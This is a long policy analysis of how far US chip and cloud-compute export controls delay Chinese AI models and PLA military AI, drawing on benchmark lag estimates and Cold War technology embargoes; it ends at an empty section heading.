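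China could also trail for reasons that have little to do with chips. Qian reports that Chinese companies pay AI researchers roughly an eighth of what American laboratories do. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

Chinese developers do not seem to have a large advantage in data either. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, and much of what Chinese people write is inside apps that outside companies cannot search, so developers in both countries pretrain largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Chinese companies also buy specialized data for post-training, but the Chinese industry that produces it is still young.

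The formula assumes that methods improve equally fast on both sides. If AI systems speed up AI research, the side with more chips may pull further ahead.

A military also has to turn a model into a working system. Suppose the PLA needs three years to build and test a planning system around a new language model, and a chip shortage delays that model by ten months. If engineers can do nothing until it arrives, the system will be ten months late. If they can develop the rest with an older model and swap in the new one at the end, much of the delay may disappear. If the project is waiting for secure servers or reliable battlefield data, getting the new model sooner wouldn't speed it up. The lag in civilian models is therefore a poor estimate of the lag in military systems.

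### The measured gap

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American. Most evaluators measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by scoring many models on the same tests and finding when an American model first matched a given Chinese one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is 50% when the task's difficulty equals the model's ability. This lets CAISI combine tests of very different difficulty into one score.

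CAISI first applied this to DeepSeek V4 Pro and later, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), to a model from Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same Z.AI model on hacking tasks. Barry measured that model's successor for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Others compare open-weight with closed models, which is nearly the same comparison because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, compared them by the length of the tasks they can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

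| Evaluator | Model or group | Lag behind the best American or closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months in hacking |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months in hacking |
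| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models, September 2026 | 4.4 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released only two months earlier. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, V4 Pro solved 74 percent of the tasks, against 81 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept secret, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the secret test is probably the better guide. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda, but CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results.

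Mozilla also has a stake in this, since it promotes open models. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart. A gap that small is consistent with a lag of several months, because the best models already solve nearly all the tasks in some tests, and small differences in score can take months to make up.

The gap between Chinese and American models usually looks smallest just after a major Chinese release and grows again as American companies bring out new models. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a widely used index when Moonshot released it in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By September it had fallen to ninth.

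Even in July, K3 was well behind the best American models in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while they completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 tasks involving flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so on 20 on average. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a military that downloaded it would already have a useful tool against weakly defended networks.

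The gap may have widened since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. It suggests the lag could reach nine months but gives no source, and the index had recently changed its tests. The longer-term trend is unclear. CAISI's results in May showed the gap widening, but The Decoder points out that the index used to rank K3 showed it roughly steady.

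Most of these measurements are between four and eight months, at or below the low end of the formula's results. Kimi K2 Thinking allows a more direct comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about a sixteenth of the computing power used for GPT-5. With *g* at 12, the formula gives a lag of 13 months, but on Epoch AI's index the model was about level with the best American models of seven months earlier. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so this is only a rough test.

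Chinese developers have apparently made up for part of their disadvantage by copying answers, using published research, and devoting a larger share of their chips to training. The measurements also cover only released models, so they exclude any that either side keeps private.

### Complaints about chips and signs of trouble in deployment

In July 2025, Chris Miller wrote in AI Frontiers that the controls had barely affected the quality of Chinese models. The later measurements mostly support him, if "barely" allows for a lag of several months. DeepSeek's founder was worried about chips at the time, and so was Wang Qi, a Tencent Cloud executive, who warned that a shortage could slow AI adoption by making models more expensive to run or limiting how many people could use them.

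Companies' spending is better evidence than their complaints. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reports that Tencent cut its capital spending by 25 percent in one year because it could not get enough chips, while large American cloud companies were increasing theirs. Tencent had the money to buy more chips.

A shortage should hurt deployment more than training, because every additional user needs computing power. Reasoning models increase that need, since they do many more calculations for each answer.

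The evidence of a shortage is mixed. DeepSeek and Moonshot both ran short of capacity after releasing popular models, yet many Chinese data centers stood idle. Miller suggests that the controls may have contributed to the idle capacity by persuading state-owned firms that AI chips were important, so that they bought chips they could not use well, though he considers the evidence weak. Chinese models are also fairly cheap to use. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Low prices may reflect efficient design, or a company may be pricing below its costs to win customers.

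The gap is wider than the headline figures for a military unit with one server, because Mozilla's comparison uses the best open-weight models running on large data-center systems. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

### Why nobody can observe the delay

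The formula gives China's lag from its whole shortage, but the controls caused only part of that shortage. Without them, Chinese companies would still have had less money to spend than American ones and would have had to compete for the same chips. If China's effective compute would have been a fraction *s* of the leader's instead of *r*, the delay caused by the controls is ln(*s*/*r*)/ln(*g*). Nobody knows the right value of *s*, but with *r* at 1/8 and *g* at 12 again, the delay is 6.7 months if *s* is 1/2 and 3.3 months if *s* is 1/4.

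Epoch AI's comparison cannot show how much the controls delayed Chinese models, because it starts in 2023, after the first controls were imposed. The average gap of seven months is consistent with a seven-month delay if Chinese models would otherwise have caught up, but also with almost no delay if they would have been about that far behind anyway.

Even a known delay can have several causes. Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips, and its failed attempt to train a model on them delayed the model's release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). American controls made Nvidia chips harder to get, but Beijing's pressure and the faults in Huawei's system also contributed, and there is no clear way to tell how much of the delay each caused.

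Developers' release schedules come closest to providing the missing comparison. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, K4 would be due around January 2027, but a person familiar with the company told Reuters that it could slip to the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power, and the person said capacity in China could not make up the difference. With *g* at 12, the formula gives a six-month delay for a developer that loses about 70 percent of its computing power. A loss of that size seems plausible for a company that rents its training chips and prefers foreign providers.

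Z.AI's case is less clear. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One source told Reuters that the new American rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later, but the same source said that American companies' defenses against copying had already delayed the model. AI projects also often run late for reasons unrelated to American policy. All of these accounts come from unnamed people describing plans that may change.

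A delay at Moonshot might delay the PLA less, because the PLA can switch to whichever open-weight model is best. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centers than other Chinese developers do, which train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If DeepSeek or Z.AI trains a strong model on Huawei's chips and publishes it on time, the PLA would lose little from a delay at Moonshot.

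## What earlier technology embargoes achieved

The restrictions on AI chips are only four years old, so it is too early to tell how long they will work. But four earlier attempts by governments to withhold technology from rivals are old enough to judge. The Soviet Union was still behind in computing after four decades of embargo. China, however, built the world's fastest supercomputer without American chips about a year after the United States refused to supply them.

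### The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and all of NATO except Iceland. It had no treaty, and each government enforced the common lists itself. The lists covered computers, software, telecommunications and machine tools.

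In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy the System/360, IBM's main family of computers, in a program called Ryad. They hoped to save time and money and to run the software that IBM's customers had already written. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* described the effort as at least three years behind schedule. A 1978 computing journal article, *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, called the result "effectively a reverse engineering" of the IBM machines and backward by Western and Japanese standards. IBM released the System/370 in 1970, and the Soviet bloc spent the second half of the decade copying that.

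Chips were harder still to copy. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a 1987 review with access to American intelligence files, explains that copying a densely packed chip depends much more on the factory's processes than on anything visible in the chip. Even when American companies had every detail of the process, they needed great care and a lot of time to duplicate a product in their own foreign subsidiaries. An undated CIA report from Ryad's early years said that Western controls had so far kept the Soviets from getting the technology to mass-produce integrated circuits.

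The Soviets got around the embargo on a large scale. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were stealing foreign technology, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025). A KGB officer code-named Farewell gave the West documents showing that the program had met more than 3,500 requests for hardware and papers between 1976 and 1980. About 70 percent of the items were under export controls. Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, at one point had more than 75 companies, many of them fronts. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviets seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment, but some got through.

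CoCom's members also made exceptions for themselves, thousands a year in the 1970s. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

In the best-known breach, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviets a few advanced milling machines in late 1983 and early 1984, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controls and software. The Soviets used them to mass-produce quieter propellers, which made their submarines much harder to track, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The machines cost $17 million, according to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. Toshiba had turned the Soviets down before, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it agreed to sell after learning that French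 companies were selling them similar equipment.

Officials called such machines keystone equipment, because a few of them let the buyer make large quantities of other goods. In 1987 the National Academies concluded that losing a few units of most other products was unlikely to matter much militarily. Lithography machines are the closest equivalent to keystone equipment today. AI chips fit the argument less well, because a PLA laboratory can use a smuggled server as soon as it arrives, without having to copy the chips.

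### How far behind the Soviets were, and why

American officials tried repeatedly to measure the Soviet lag. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up", predicted that the lag would grow for the rest of the decade. The table shows this and other estimates, some as quoted by Lind and Mastanduno and by Merton.

| Estimate | Field | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
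| Maurice Mountain, Defense Department, 1978 | Electronics | 2 to 5 years |
| CIA, 1985 | Computers | 3 to more than 10 years |
| Defense Department, 1985 | Microelectronics | 4 to 6 years, down from 10 to 12 a decade earlier |
| CIA, 1986 | Semiconductors | 8 to 9 years |
| National Academies, 1987 | Most technology with both civilian and military uses | 5 to 10 years |
| National Academies, 1991 | Most key technologies | At least 5 to 10 years |

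The Defense Department and the CIA gave widely different assessments of Soviet chips within a year of each other. The Defense Department wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to stress how much the Soviets had gained by theft. Still, nobody cited in the table thought the Soviets had caught up.

All but one of these figures measure the gap, not the delay the embargo caused. Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, credited them with contributing to the American lead. According to Merton, the CIA judged in its 1986 report that controls were only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. Philip Hanson, a British economist who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

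Many specialists blamed the Soviet Union's technological lag mainly on its own economy. Managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new equipment put those quotas at risk. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many of them unused years later, while 85 percent of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. Thane Gustafson argued in *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981) that imported technology has lasting effects only if the buyer can absorb it, spread it beyond one or two showcase sites and build on it. In *Chip War*, the historian Chris Miller argues that copying kept the Soviet chip industry behind because the West had moved on by the time Soviet engineers had fully reproduced a Western production line.

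The lag hurt the Soviet armed forces less than it hurt Soviet industry. In 1987 the National Academies found that Soviet weapons in service were often as modern as Western ones. The Soviets put their best people and materials into weapons, and Western weapons often used older technology than civilian products. The lag had more effect on systems that needed a lot of computing, and the CIA expected it to constrain missile defense and large command networks. This pattern largely holds for the PLA today, whose weapons run mainly on ordinary chips.

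In 1990, CoCom's members lifted controls on most personal computers, which the Soviets could by then buy legally from Taiwan and South Korea. They disbanded CoCom in 1994 because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

### Soviet nuclear help and the Chinese bomb

In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build nuclear weapons and promised it a sample bomb. In 1958 China began building a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou with Soviet help. In June 1959 Moscow refused to supply the bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its advisers from China. The Chinese named their own bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal.

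China needed to smuggle little after the Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear aid, because it already had a partly built plant and many of its leading physicists had trained abroad. It tested its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964, using about 15 kilograms of uranium enriched at Lanzhou. It tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb 32 months later, in June 1967. The United States had taken more than seven years to go from an atomic bomb test to a full-scale hydrogen bomb test.

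The test came a little over five years after Moscow refused to send the sample and four years after the advisers left. The loss of Soviet help delayed the test by less than that, because China would have needed some of this time anyway. China did not need Moscow to reverse its decision, because Chinese engineers became able to do the work themselves.

China's nuclear weapons program had an easier task than the Soviet computer program for two reasons. Its goal did not keep changing, because a bomb that would have worked in 1945 was just as useful in 1964. China could also start with very small quantities of enriched uranium. According to one estimate, the Lanzhou plant could perform about 20,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, a year in 1964. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 200 units, so the plant could make about 100 kilograms a year,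 enough for six or seven bombs like China's first.

China was also very poor at the time, but it still finished one project that had first claim on all its resources. For the PLA, building a language model good enough for a particular job is a similar goal, unlike keeping up with the best American models.

### Intel's chips and the Sunway TaihuLight

In June 2013 Tianhe-2, designed at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, became the world's fastest supercomputer. It ran on 80,000 Intel processors. In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade, because it believed the university's supercomputers were being used in work on nuclear explosives.

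In June 2016 a different Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 and used about 41,000 processors, all designed in China. Chinese engineers had been developing Sunway processors for years, mainly for the military, and had already built a large supercomputer with them in 2011. That timing makes it unlikely that the refusal backfired, although some people took TaihuLight as proof that it had. The refusal may have brought the project more attention and money, but it can't have started it.

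The delay to Tianhe-2 is a better measure of the refusal's effect. Its builders had hoped to finish the upgrade around 2015, but the upgraded machine, with accelerator chips that the university designed to replace Intel's, did not appear in the world ranking until June 2018. The refusal may therefore have delayed that one computer by two or three years.

The university also kept getting Intel chips for other machines. Gregory Allen of CSIS, whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, calls the ban "completely ineffective" at stopping sales through shell companies that worked for the Chinese military. China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, under American restrictions since the 1990s, was also buying Intel and Nvidia chips. Some of the same chips were for sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

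China still depended on American processors after TaihuLight was built. In November 2015, 108 of the 109 Chinese computers among the world's 500 fastest used American processor designs, and one new machine could not replace them. TaihuLight was also less suited to work that moves a lot of data, because it had slightly less memory than Tianhe-2 despite being much faster.

Huawei faces a much harder task because it has to mass-produce its chips. Washington also restricts more than it did in 2015, when Chinese designers could still have their chips made in Taiwan.

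### The satellites without American parts

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed after launch. American companies helped investigate the failure, and members of Congress feared that their work had also helped China's missile program. Congress responded with a law that put commercial satellites and their parts under the State Department's arms-export rules, known as ITAR, from 1999. The rules kept American satellites off Chinese rockets and also applied to foreign satellites with American parts.

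No other major supplier adopted similar rules. The French company Alcatel Space began offering an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. Alcatel's share of the world market rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, according to The Space Review. An executive at Com Dev, a satellite component maker, told Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that the company had also cut its dependence on American parts because licenses took too long.

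In a later BIS survey of the American space industry, 257 organizations, or 22.5 percent of those that answered the question, said the rules had led foreign customers to avoid American parts.

The damage to American manufacturers is harder to establish. An Air Force study found that their share of the world market fell from 63 percent in the late 1990s to 41 percent from 2002 onward. Merton gives a steeper fall, from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. A study reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* already blamed the rules for a 30-point drop in 2000.

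Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, disputes the usual explanation for the drop. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order. If the study of 2000 counted sales this way, most of the drop came from orders placed before the rules changed. The early 2000s also brought a recession and a collapse in telecommunications. By 2013 the American share had risen to 69 percent, with the strict rules still in force.

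The State Department found that Alcatel's French successor, Thales Alenia Space, had been using American parts in its best-selling satellite model, which it advertised as ITAR-free. American suppliers had shipped the parts without the right licenses. By 2013 the company had dropped the whole ITAR-free line.

Foreign companies therefore found it harder to do without American parts than the usual account suggests. For several years, China still got the modern Western satellites it wanted to launch on its rockets. It was also building its own satellites, and launched the first test satellite of its BeiDou navigation system in 2000. Hoffner says researchers still need to find out how much the rules slowed China down. In 2014 Washington moved commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's more flexible rules, but Congress kept the ban on sales to China.

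### Why some denials lasted longer than others

The cases differ in several ways at once, and four are too few to tell how much each difference mattered.

| Case | Target | Who could supply the technology | Quantity needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computing | Moving fast | The United States and its allies | Mass production | Still years behind after four decades |
| Chinese bomb | Fixed | The Soviet Union, the only willing supplier | One device to begin with | Tested four years after the advisers left |
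| Tianhe-2 upgrade | Moving fast | Mainly Intel | One machine | Delayed by perhaps two or three years |
| Satellites | Moving slowly | The United States and Europe | A few a year | French alternative on sale within three years |
| AI chips today | Moving fast | American chip designers; American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers | Thousands for the PLA's present uses, millions to match American industry | Undecided |

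China's attempt to match Nvidia resembles the Soviet attempt to match IBM. The National Academies noted in 1991 that a new generation of computer products could appear less than two years after the last, and Nvidia now releases new generations of chips at that pace.

AI models are much easier to copy than chips. Soviet engineers needed years to reproduce an IBM computer, but the PLA can download an open-weight model.

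The cases also differ in how much had to be produced. A government can build one bomb or one supercomputer at almost any cost, using its best engineers, even if most of the parts it makes are defective, but it can't make millions of chips that way. The PLA's recorded chip orders are closer in scale to the TaihuLight supercomputer than to the Soviet computer industry. The cases in which denial failed quickly may therefore be the better guide to the PLA's present uses, while the Soviet case may tell us more about whether China can train and run AI on the American scale.

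### Allies then and now

An embargo works only if all the important suppliers take part, as the cases of the French satellites and machine tools showed. On paper, the United States is in a stronger position than it was under CoCom, because so few countries make advanced chipmaking equipment. A foreign manufacturer would also find American technology much harder to avoid than Alcatel did. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS told Congress that virtually no chip anywhere is made without some American tools or design software.

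The allies have more to lose this time, however. Lind and Mastanduno point out that trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. The Netherlands, which faced a direct military threat from the Soviet Union, does not face one from China.

Even CoCom's members quarreled, and Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* examines how they managed to cooperate at all. The system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the list of restricted goods was short and clearly military. In the early 1980s the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told the companies to fulfill their contracts. The new American rule on rented computing power also applies to companies in other countries, so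 strict enforcement could cause similar quarrels.

The United States and its allies also no longer have a body like CoCom to make them impose controls at the same time. Washington announced its chip controls months before Japan and the Netherlands followed, and Chinese companies used the time to stockpile lithography machines.

### China's wealth and its civilian market

The comparison with the Soviet Union is weakest on the economy. Soviet factories often could not use the technology that spies brought home, whereas Chinese companies can use what they acquire and have hundreds of millions of customers whose purchases fund the next version. Lind and Mastanduno note that China makes about 80 percent of the world's exported solar cells and 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries, industries in which Chinese companies learned from foreigners and then overtook them. They conclude that controls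 will probably weaken over time and may even speed up Chinese innovation.

Their evidence on chips is less convincing than their historical evidence. They cite Huawei's 2023 phone, which had a Chinese-made 7-nanometer processor, as a sign that China was escaping the controls, but SMIC made that processor with imported lithography machines. Solar cells and batteries were also easier to master than chips, because Chinese factories could buy equipment on the open market while they learned. No country has built a complete advanced chip industry without foreign tools, and the United States and its allies rely on one another for those tools.

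The Soviet record does not show how much China's stronger economy will help it, because historians cannot separate the effects of the embargo from those of Soviet mismanagement. China is the first real test of a long embargo on a rich and capable rival. If the embargo was the main reason the Soviet Union lagged, China could stay behind for as long as the allies keep the restricted machines from it. The CIA thought mismanagement was the main reason, in which case the same restrictions should hold China back for a much shorter time.

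## Are customer checks a temporary half-measure? The argument and the competing views

Customer checks on rented computing power are newer than the other American restrictions and easier to get around than most of them. The argument that they are only a temporary half-measure has four steps:

1. The checks reach only computing power that the United States can influence, mainly because American companies designed the chips.
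2. They establish who a customer is, which reveals little about military use in a country where civilian and military work overlap.
3. China depends less and less on computing power of this kind.
4. The checks can therefore delay China's military AI but can't deny it anything for good.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in this form, so this version combines points from different writers. Tan (2026) comes closest in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article that describes how customers hide their identities and how Beijing's push for domestic chips weakens American leverage. Tan still expects Washington to need some limit on cloud access eventually. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, published after the first chip controls, went further and advised against any restrictions on Chinese customers' cloud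 access, because they did not look feasible and might do harm.

### How much the checks reach

The checks can't restrict the use of Huawei chips in Chinese data centers or American chips that smugglers have already delivered. But Chinese developers depend heavily on the chips they rent. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the power in its clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. That third equaled roughly 1.2 million H100s. Tan reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, about 45 times what the November rule allows without a license.

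ChinaTalk also estimated that for every tenth of the rented computing power that the rule stops, China's supply for frontier training would be slightly more than a month late by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop about half of the rented computing power to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

This is a delay in chips, and the delay in models would be shorter. If China's computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, as the world's does, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in six months. But if growth in computing power and better methods together raise effective compute twelvefold a year, making up that factor of 1.6 takes just over two months.

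Enforcement is the largest unknown in ChinaTalk's model. The rule exempts computing power used only for recommendation systems. The company that runs the two largest sites in Johor gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, whose apps rely on such systems. If BIS interprets the exemption generously, much of the computing power in Johor could be exempt. Chinese companies are also looking for ways to rent chips in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Industry insiders told the newspaper that this would be risky and that clusters big enough for training would be hard to find.

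Political support for the rule is also uncertain. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, resigned in November during a scandal but returned on November 23 with President Trump's help, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk, the former State Department official, calls the rule a major step but says it is "all going to come down to enforcement".

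### Whether identity is a poor guide to use

The November rule avoids part of this problem by applying to every company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so an operator only has to work out which customers are Chinese, not which of them serve the PLA. Tan points out that even this can be difficult when customers use shell companies or disguise their internet addresses. But a developer that needs thousands of chips will find it harder to hide than a small laboratory.

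Military use matters again when BIS decides whether to grant a license. According to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, BIS can in principle approve harmless cloud customers and refuse others, whereas it could not tell who was using the chips sold to China.

Open-weight models make "harmless" hard to define, though. Suppose BIS licenses a Chinese company with no military contracts, and the company trains a language model on the rented chips and publishes the weights. The PLA can download the model the same day. The operator identified its customer correctly and the customer told the truth, but the military still benefits. Monitoring the training run would not have helped, because nothing in it would show who would later download the model. To prevent this, BIS would have to refuse the license or require the company to keep the model closed.

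Monitoring would be more useful against military customers that rent computing directly, because work such as simulating a nuclear explosion or guessing passwords is recognizable. Tan notes that cloud companies are technically able to monitor what customers run, though they generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. The objection about identity is therefore strongest for models that the PLA adopts from civilian companies, which are also the main way the rule could affect the PLA.

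### Whether China's dependence is shrinking

In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China rented more than a third of its computing power. In November, its estimate was about a fifth. ChinaTalk had changed its model in between, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that renting declined rapidly. The amount of rented computing power was also growing quickly. From January to October, data centers in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

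Chinese companies also planned to keep using foreign chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have nearly doubled the computing power Chinese companies could use abroad. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, so they evidently expected to need it into the early 2030s.

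DeepSeek may show how quickly that need is disappearing. People familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times that DeepSeek was training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, after failing to train R2 on them. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Paul Triolo, who works for a consultancy, said Chinese chipmakers could start catching up with demand in 2027, although developers still tell him they prefer Nvidia. Hindustan Times puts China at least 10 years behind in making the best chips. Both estimates could be right, since Chinese factories could make many more chips without making them as good as Nvidia's.

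Rented American chips probably make up a shrinking share of the chips China uses, but its leading developers are unlikely to stop depending on them before the end of the decade. The PLA's own laboratories depend on them much less, since even Huawei's current production could cover the labs' recorded needs if Beijing gave the labs priority.

### Why a temporary control may still be worth having

The half-measure argument is right that customer checks can't permanently deny China anything. But neither can any other AI control, because better methods keep reducing the computing power a given task needs, as a speaker points out in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*.

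The checks also make other controls possible. Egan and Heim expected them to warn the government of major advances in AI, and according to Lawfare, the version proposed in 2024 would show officials who was training advanced models on American servers.

Tan adds that closing off rentals makes chip licenses more valuable in negotiations. If Washington offers to sell China a chip slightly better than Huawei's in return for a concession, the offer is worth little as long as Chinese companies can rent Blackwells in Johor.

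None of this helps the United States unless someone uses the information, the bargaining power or the time. People who agree that the checks only gain time still disagree about how much time they gain and how to use it.

### Restricting tools, chips and cloud together

Some supporters of the controls think the United States can keep a lasting advantage if it restricts chipmaking machines, finished chips and rented computing power all at once, because each restriction makes the others harder to evade. Without the limits on machines, China could make its own advanced chips, and without the limits on renting, Chinese developers would respond to a ban on chip sales by renting computing power in Malaysia. On this view, customer checks are a half-measure if Washington adopts them alone.

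The best evidence for this view is how quickly training runs are growing. CSIS thinks China might still keep pace with American runs of 300,000 to 500,000 chips. But if current trends continue, a single frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030. Three million B200s have about as much computing power as 6.8 million H100s. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic forecast, Huawei makes the equivalent of only 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, so one such run would need 38 to 57 percent of a year's production. Chips in 2030 will be faster than the B200, which would make the run even harder to match.

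Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the premise of this view, arguing that AI has no finish line beyond which the leader is safe and that competitors can and will copy any advance. It compares an AI lead with the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted four years. It adds that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three months while Washington was tightening its controls.

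These figures exaggerate the change. Most evaluators put the gap at four to eight months in 2026, and it averaged about seven months from 2023 to 2025. The point about the finish line is stronger, because a lasting lead requires the United States to keep the restrictions in place indefinitely, and it has already reversed itself on the H20 and the H200. Some planners seem to have expected only a temporary advantage. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was meant partly to make other countries depend on American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

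A lasting lead at the frontier would also not stop the PLA from doing work that needs only a few servers. The lead would matter militarily only if the most advanced models gave a large advantage over the open-weight models that anyone can download.

### Buying time for the Pentagon

Bresnick advises American planners to treat export controls as "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". While the controls hold, Bresnick wants American forces to protect themselves against AI-assisted surveillance, prepare for floods of fake or manipulated data, and try out AI tools of their own so they can adopt the good ones quickly. China will keep designing chips and training models in the meantime, so the Pentagon cannot recover any time it wastes.

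This view requires the controls to achieve less than a lasting advantage, and it fits the evidence better. It also explains why even a short delay might be useful. Chinese strategists distrust the PLA's chain of command, and Bresnick thinks the PLA may want AI decision-support tools partly to make up for a weak and inexperienced officer corps. If so, the PLA could gain more from such tools than a military with better officers, and the United States would benefit from every month the PLA goes without them.

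But the delay would mostly affect tools built on large language models, such as those for planning operations or reading intercepted messages. Bresnick's list also includes AI-assisted surveillance, which relies largely on image recognition, and Bresnick accepts that image recognition does not necessarily need advanced chips. American forces would have to defend against that surveillance on the same schedule with or without the controls.

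A two-month delay may also be too short for the Pentagon to use, because it plans its spending a year or more ahead and is already short of secure computing power for its own AI. If American forces need three years to adopt a planning tool, delaying Chinese models by two months will hardly change who has such a tool first. To matter, the delays would have to add up over several years of enforcement, or the Pentagon would have to move much faster than it usually does.

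### A policy that the technology has outgrown

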